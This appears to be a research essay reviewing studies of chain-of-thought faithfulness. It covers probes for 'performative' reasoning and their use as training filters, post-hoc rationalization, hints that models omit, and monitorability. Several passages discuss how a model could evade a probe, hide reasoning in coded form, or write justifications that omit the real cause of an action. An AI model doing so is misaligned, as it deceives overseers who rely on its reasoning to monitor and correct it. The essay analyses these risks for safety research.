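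They cut each chain after every step and forced the model to answer. If *c* was the first step at which the forced answer was correct, they counted every later step as performative. The performative share of a chain of *T* steps is (*T* − *c*)/(*T* − 1). For example, if the forced answer is first correct after step 4 of 10, the share is 6/9, or 67%. They then used these labels to train an attention probe that estimates from the activations whether a step comes after the answer was available.

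Parekh and Goyal then use the probe as a filter during reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. They feed each chain to a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's activations. A response whose average score is above a threshold gets no reward, even if it is correct. The table compares training with and without this filter. "Flagged" is the share of chains the probe scored at 0.9 or higher, except for tool use, where it is the average share of planning blocks within a run.

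| Task | Test items | Flagged, no filter | Flagged, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 500 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| Programming | 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

The abstract reports that performative reasoning fell by 11% to 100%. The 100% drop, in school mathematics, was from three chains to none, and the 50% drop, on MMLU-Redux, was from eight chains to four. For tool use, the confidence intervals overlap. Only programming shows a large, clear drop, from 35 flagged chains to 10. For programming, the abstract's claim that accuracy was preserved or improved relies on the best score during training. In the final test, the filtered model solved slightly fewer problems.

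The filter did more than shorten the text. When Parekh and Goyal penalized length instead, the programming chains became shorter than with the filter, but the flagged share rose to 37.4%. Other language models, which were not given the probe's scores, also rated the filtered chains better. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of 100 programming chains as faithful, up from 49%, though the conference abstract of *Drop the Act* attributes the same 24-point gain to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge found more padding in the unfiltered programming chain only 57% of the time (50% would mean no difference).

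What the probe detects is also uncertain. Only about a third of the highest-scoring unfiltered programming chains ended in a correct program, yet a step counts as performative only if the model could already give a correct answer. Either the models often could have given a correct program earlier but ended with an incorrect one, or the probe flagged many chains that don't meet the definition. The probe may partly detect a stylistic habit. Headings that restart a finished solution, such as "Approach" or "Explanation", appeared in 72% of the high-scoring chains and 3% of the low-scoring ones, and the filtered model never used them.

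### Committing later or hiding it better

A model can satisfy this filter without deciding any later. In the ten-step example, the performative share falls to zero whether the model stops writing at step 4 or first reaches the answer at step 10. It would also be zero for a model that reached the answer before its first word and then wrote a single sentence to justify it. The chains became shorter on three of the four tasks, and in the paper's own mathematics example the filtered model stops where the other model continues for six more steps. So the trained model probably commits about as early as before and then stops writing, which makes the text less misleading.

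The model might also continue past its answer in a style the probe misses. Parekh and Goyal cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade a probe, and running theirs on a frozen copy of the original model is a sensible precaution. The probe reads only the copy's activations, so the model in training can't evade it by rearranging its own, though it can still change its wording. For the same reason, a low score shows how the original model reacts to the text, not what the trained model has internally decided.

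As a check, they forced answers from the programming chains again and found that the probe still separated performative chains from the others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 throughout training. But if every score fell by half, the AUROC would stay the same and far fewer chains would cross the 0.9 cutoff. It would be more convincing to calculate the performative share directly from the new forced answers, before and after training. A second probe, trained on the filtered model's own activations, is better evidence against hiding. It flagged 6.9% of the filtered model's chains, close to the original probe's 7.6%.

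Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalizing a model during training when a probe can confidently read its choice early, a more direct approach that they have not tested. The frozen copy would not help, because at the last prompt token it has seen only the prompt, so its score would stay the same however the trained model changed. The probe would have to read the model being trained. Even then, all eight responses to a prompt would share one pre-generation state and receive the same penalty, which cancels out when training compares them with their average. The penalty would have to act directly on the activations, as PreSafe's extra layer does, but in the opposite direction. This would train the model to defeat that probe, and storing the same information in another form may be easier than delaying the choice.

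The penalty could also apply to choices that are predictable for a good reason, such as declining when no listed tool can play a song. Training against such predictions could push the model to obscure the fact that no tool fits, or to act less consistently, without making it deliberate more. Replacing the model's chains of thought with misleading ones, both before and after training, would test whether the choice had moved into the chain. If it had, a misleading chain should change the action more often after training, and a new probe, trained from scratch on the retrained model, should predict the action less accurately from the last prompt token.

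## What an early decision would mean for the chain of thought as an explanation

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalizing early decisions because they hope that a model that decides later will reason more faithfully. They also warn that a reasoning model's chain of thought may be, at best, "a misleading indicator" of what drives its decisions. A sceptic could argue for this from timing alone:

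1. The model settled its action before it wrote the chain of thought.
2. A later event cannot cause an earlier one.
3. An explanation of an action has to give the action's causes.

Therefore the chain of thought does not explain the action.

### Deciding early and acting later

Whether the model settled on its action in advance is an empirical question, and it probably did for some choices and not others. Even for tool calls, the probes and steering tests show an early lean more clearly than a settled choice. But suppose the model did settle on a tool call before writing its first word.

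If a model decides before it writes its chain of thought, the chain did not produce the decision. The chain could still help to produce the action, because the model acts only after writing it. Similarly, if someone decides at breakfast to buy milk, writes "milk" on a list and reads the list in the shop, she buys milk partly because of the list. If someone else had changed the word to "eggs", she might have bought eggs. Cox and colleagues' models behaved a little like this when they followed misleading chains on questions they could answer without a chain.

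A model that calls a tool also has to choose what to put in the call. For the request about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model writes in its chain of thought that this is a state in Mexico, that the location should therefore be "Quintana Roo, Mexico", and that the temperature will be in Fahrenheit by default. Even if the model had decided to make the call by the last prompt token, it may have worked out the location only in the chain. The chain could then help explain the call's contents, even though it had no influence on the decision to make the call.

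### A judge's written reasons

The third premise is ambiguous, because "give the causes" can mean either to state them or to be one of them. An accident report states why a bridge collapsed without having contributed to the collapse. A text written after a decision can likewise state the decision's causes. If an explanation has to be a cause itself, the sceptic's conclusion follows, but the premise would also rule out accident reports and most historical writing as explanations.

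Suppose a judge acquits a defendant because the only witness could not have seen the street from where he stood. A week later, she writes down this reason. The document did not affect her verdict, but it explains it correctly. If she had instead acquitted him because she disliked the prosecutor, the same document, written on the same day, would be a false explanation.

Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and they point out that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. A model might use the extra tokens only as computing time, or hide its real reasoning in them in coded form. They still think post-hoc reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful. That seems right, because a model that has already chosen could write almost anything, while a model that needs the content of its text to reach a choice is limited in how far that text can depart from what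 produced the choice.

A judge remembers the hearing, whereas a model may have no comparable access to its earlier computation. It could have some access, because when it generates each new token it can use the activations at the prompt tokens, where any early decision would have formed. But it may ignore that information and write the reasons people usually give for such an action. For the song request, both methods would probably produce the same sentence about the missing playback function. The judge example therefore shows that an explanation written after a decision can be true, but gives no reason to think that a particular one is.

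A chain of thought can also give the right reasons for an answer but mislead readers about how undecided the model still was. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, Boppana and colleagues compare this to a failure of cooperation in conversation. A listener normally assumes that someone who says "I need to recall the term" hasn't recalled it yet. The researchers suggest that readers who assume the same of a reasoning model will often be wrong, because training may reward clear communication only indirectly, if at all.

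### Four cases

A consideration is *operative* if it helped to produce the choice. The table covers early and late decisions, each with stated reasons that are operative and with stated reasons that are not. The requests come from tests by Esakkiraja and colleagues, but the inner workings are invented for illustration.

| Choice settles | Stated reason | What happens inside the model | If the cited fact changes |
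|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chain | Operative | For "Baby Shark", the model finds no playback function while processing the prompt and settles on declining. The chain cites the missing function. | Offered a playback function, the model calls it. |
| Before the chain | Not operative | For the salon in Pleasanton, the model settles on a call because the request names a city and the tool accepts one. The chain cites the tool's ability to find hair stylists. | Offered a tool that finds dentists, the model still makes the call. |
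| During the chain | Operative | For the weather in Quintana Roo, the model is unsure whether the tool accepts a state. It rereads the tool's description, finds a format that fits, and makes the call. The chain cites the format. | Without that format in the description, the model asks for a city. |
| During the chain | Not operative | For the salon, the model hesitates repeatedly, then asks for details because hesitant chains in its training data usually ended in a question. The chain cites the missing state. | Given "Pleasanton, California", the model finds something else to ask about. |

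The last column depends on whether the stated reason affected the choice, not on whether the choice was made early or late. Even if we knew exactly when each choice was made, we could not use that timing to distinguish the faithful chain of thought about the song from the unfaithful one about the stylists.

The actual steered run for the salon looks like the last case, since the model cited a missing state but had made the call without it in the ordinary run. But steering may have made the model give more weight to the missing state, in which case it would have influenced the decision in the steered run. Esakkiraja and colleagues could test this by steering the model on a request that names the state.

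Some evidence suggests that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithfulness don't always occur together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's prior belief is strong, its answer mostly stays the same with and without a chain of thought, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. If early decisions were the main source of unfaithfulness, we would expect unfaithful chains to be most common where beliefs were strong, though an unchanged answer is only a rough sign of an early decision.

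### Changing what the text cites

To test whether a stated reason is operative, an experimenter can change the fact it refers to and see whether the action changes. If *x* is the original prompt and *x*′ is the same prompt with the cited fact altered, the effect is

Δ = *P*(action | *x*′) − *P*(action | *x*).

Suppose the model never calls a tool in twenty runs of the song request with the volume function, but does so in nineteen of twenty runs with a playback function. Then Δ = 0.95, and the missing playback function was almost certainly part of why the model declined. The model writes a new chain in every run, so the test works whether it decides before the chain or during it. Replacing the chain while leaving the prompt alone, as in the experiments with ellipses and planted mistakes, instead tests whether the text itself influenced the action.

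The model might have produced this result just by matching the word "play", since a playback function probably has a different name from the volume function. The experimenter could check this by giving the new function an uninformative name. The experimenter should also change things the chain doesn't mention, such as the title of the song. If the model calls the volume function for some songs and not for others, its explanation leaves out something that affects its choice.

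An unchanged action is harder to interpret, because a choice can have more than one sufficient reason. For example, a model might ask for more details about a salon request if either the state or the date was missing. If both are missing, supplying only the state won't stop it from asking, even though the missing state may have been one of its reasons.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which alter the input and compare the outputs, are not suitable for explanations a model gives of itself. One common alteration is to delete the words the explanation relies on. Deleting "playback" from a tool description could garble the prompt, and the model might then change its action because of the garbling. This is a good reason to replace a fact with another realistic one rather than delete words, but it isn't a reason to reject all tests that change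 facts.

### When opposite questions get the same answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again. One question was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 runs.

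By the same reasoning, the answer to the swapped question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, its stated reason was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense. If the hemispheres had determined its first answer, as the chain implied, they should have determined the second too.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, sampling ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors on the worse version fit a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, but much lower for two reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. These strict criteria miss milder inconsistencies, so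 the figures are best read as rates of blatant failure.

The lean towards yes or no could be partly read from the model's activations before the reasoning began, which Arcuschin and colleagues take as evidence that the model rationalizes a conclusion it already favors. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may also affect which facts the model recalls. Some models gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question. If a model really recalled a different date each time, it may have based its answer on that date, and its stated reason would be false but would still have determined the answer. Putting the dates in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations, because differences in recall could not then account for a contradiction.

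### Hints that the chain leaves out

Other studies change something in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me*. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

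*Lie to Me* used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, but hints based on consistency only 35.5% of the time. The overall rate also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points between three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword match can't show that a model admitted being influenced, but a user who sees only the answer gets much less information than one who sees the chain.

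*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers draw too strong a conclusion from such omissions. It tests three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding a sentence in which a Stanford professor recommends a wrong or at least different option. It argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the professor, and that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so checking for particular words can mislead either way.

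One defense of this view compares the model to a doctor who orders a blood test for a rare disease because a colleague mentioned it. Her notes include the test but not the colleague. They are incomplete, but she still based her diagnosis on the test result. Similarly, a hint may lead a model to consider an option, which it may then choose for the reasons in its chain of thought.

The defense works only if different reasons could have led to a different answer. A doctor who would have made the same diagnosis after a negative test was following her colleague. To test a model, an experimenter could keep the hint and change a fact that the chain cites in favor of the hinted answer. If the model drops the answer, the stated reason mattered and the chain was merely incomplete. If it keeps the answer and finds another argument, the chain was probably a rationalization. Counting how often models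 mention hints can't distinguish these two cases, so the figures of 25% and 39% show that omission is common but not that the stated reasons had no effect on the answer.

### Explanations that predict behavior

An explanation that gives the real reasons for a model's answer should help an observer predict what the model will do when the facts change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person's record, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question generally used a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoids the odd prompts that deleting or inserting words can produce.

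A second language model saw the first question and the answer, then predicted how the original model would answer the second question. It did this with and without the original model's explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the predictor's accuracy without and with the explanation. This normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of 35.6%. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

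These gains are clear, but they don't all come from models reporting on themselves. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. For the best Qwen3 models, the NSG was 34.2% with their own explanations and 31.2% with those from other models. In all five model families, explanations from other models gave at least 88% of the benefit. The remainder is statistically reliable and suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. Most of the benefit, though, could come from plausible reasons that any capable model would give. Such reasons may still be true, since models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria.

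About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question, so a single reversal could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

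The results vary widely by subject. Averaged over the models, the NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for these moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the explanations of its moral choices made the predictions worse.

Most of the explanations in this study were addressed to the user, and they may state reasons better than chains of thought do. In the Qwen3 family, chains also helped the predictors, but less than the explanations did. The chains were on average more than five times as long, which may have made the important parts harder for a predictor to find. The models gave their answer and explanation in random order, so comparing the NSG for the two orders would directly test whether an explanation written after the answer is less informative.

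### Comparing stated reasons with internal ones

*Why2Speak* tries to compare the reason for speaking in a model's chain of thought with a reason in its activations. GPT-5 classified the reason given in each of Qwen3-8B's chains as one of the paper's five types of conversational problem. The stated type matched the actual one in only 37.8% of cases.

In 89 cases, the type of problem the model stated differed from the actual type. A probe predicted the type from the model's activations. Before the chain of thought, its prediction matched the actual type in 34.8% of these cases and the stated type in 25.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of the chain, it matched the actual type in 20.2% and the stated type in 40.4%. The paper concludes that the model constructs its stated reason while it reasons.

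A reason that forms during the chain can still be the real reason for the choice, especially here, where the choice also seems to form late. The reason's mismatch with the actual problem isn't evidence of unfaithfulness either, because the model may have mistaken an undefined concept for a factual error and acted on that mistake. By the end of the chain, the probe may again be detecting only what the model has just written.

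The categories are also unreliable. Two people independently classified 120 of the chains and chose the same category only 38.3% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the stated reasons affected the decision. Changing the conversation would be a better test. If the chain cites a wrong deadline, the experimenters could correct the deadline and see whether the model stays silent.

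Replacing the chain of thought with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of decisions, while keeping only the first half of the chain changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the chain's content has a modest effect on the choice, beyond the effect of having a thinking block at all. But the chain could influence the choice and still misstate the reasons for it.

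### What a reader can infer

A reader can trust a chain of thought more when the model can't do the task without it. If a model fails a long calculation when it has to answer immediately but succeeds after writing out the steps, the steps probably contribute to the answer, and someone who reads them is likely to see much of what led to it. Replacing intermediate results with wrong ones would help confirm this, since a model that relies on them should get a different answer.

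For a quick choice between two actions, such as whether to call a tool or refuse a request, the chain is weaker evidence of how the model decided. The model can often make such a choice without writing anything, as it can with an easy exam question, so the text may not contain what produced the choice. The steering experiments also show that a model can invent a fluent justification for an action without mentioning an important cause of it. A long, careful chain is therefore not enough to show that the model weighed the options carefully.

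Even if the model decides before writing its chain of thought, a reader can still use the chain to judge whether the action was justified. If the model says it can't play a song because it has no playback function, anyone can confirm this from the tool list. That is enough to check whether declining was correct, but it doesn't show whether the missing function caused the model to decline. An operator who wants to predict what the model will do once it has a playback function has to test this by adding one to the list.

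A chain's usefulness for monitoring is distinct from both its faithfulness and when the model decides. *Lie to Me* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who argue that an unfaithful chain can still be highly informative about behavior that matters for safety. It also describes a study by Meek and colleagues, in which models could appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. A model could begin leaving out such factors without any change in when it decides. A model that decided on a harmful tool call before its first word would still be easy to catch if it then wrote down what it was about to do.
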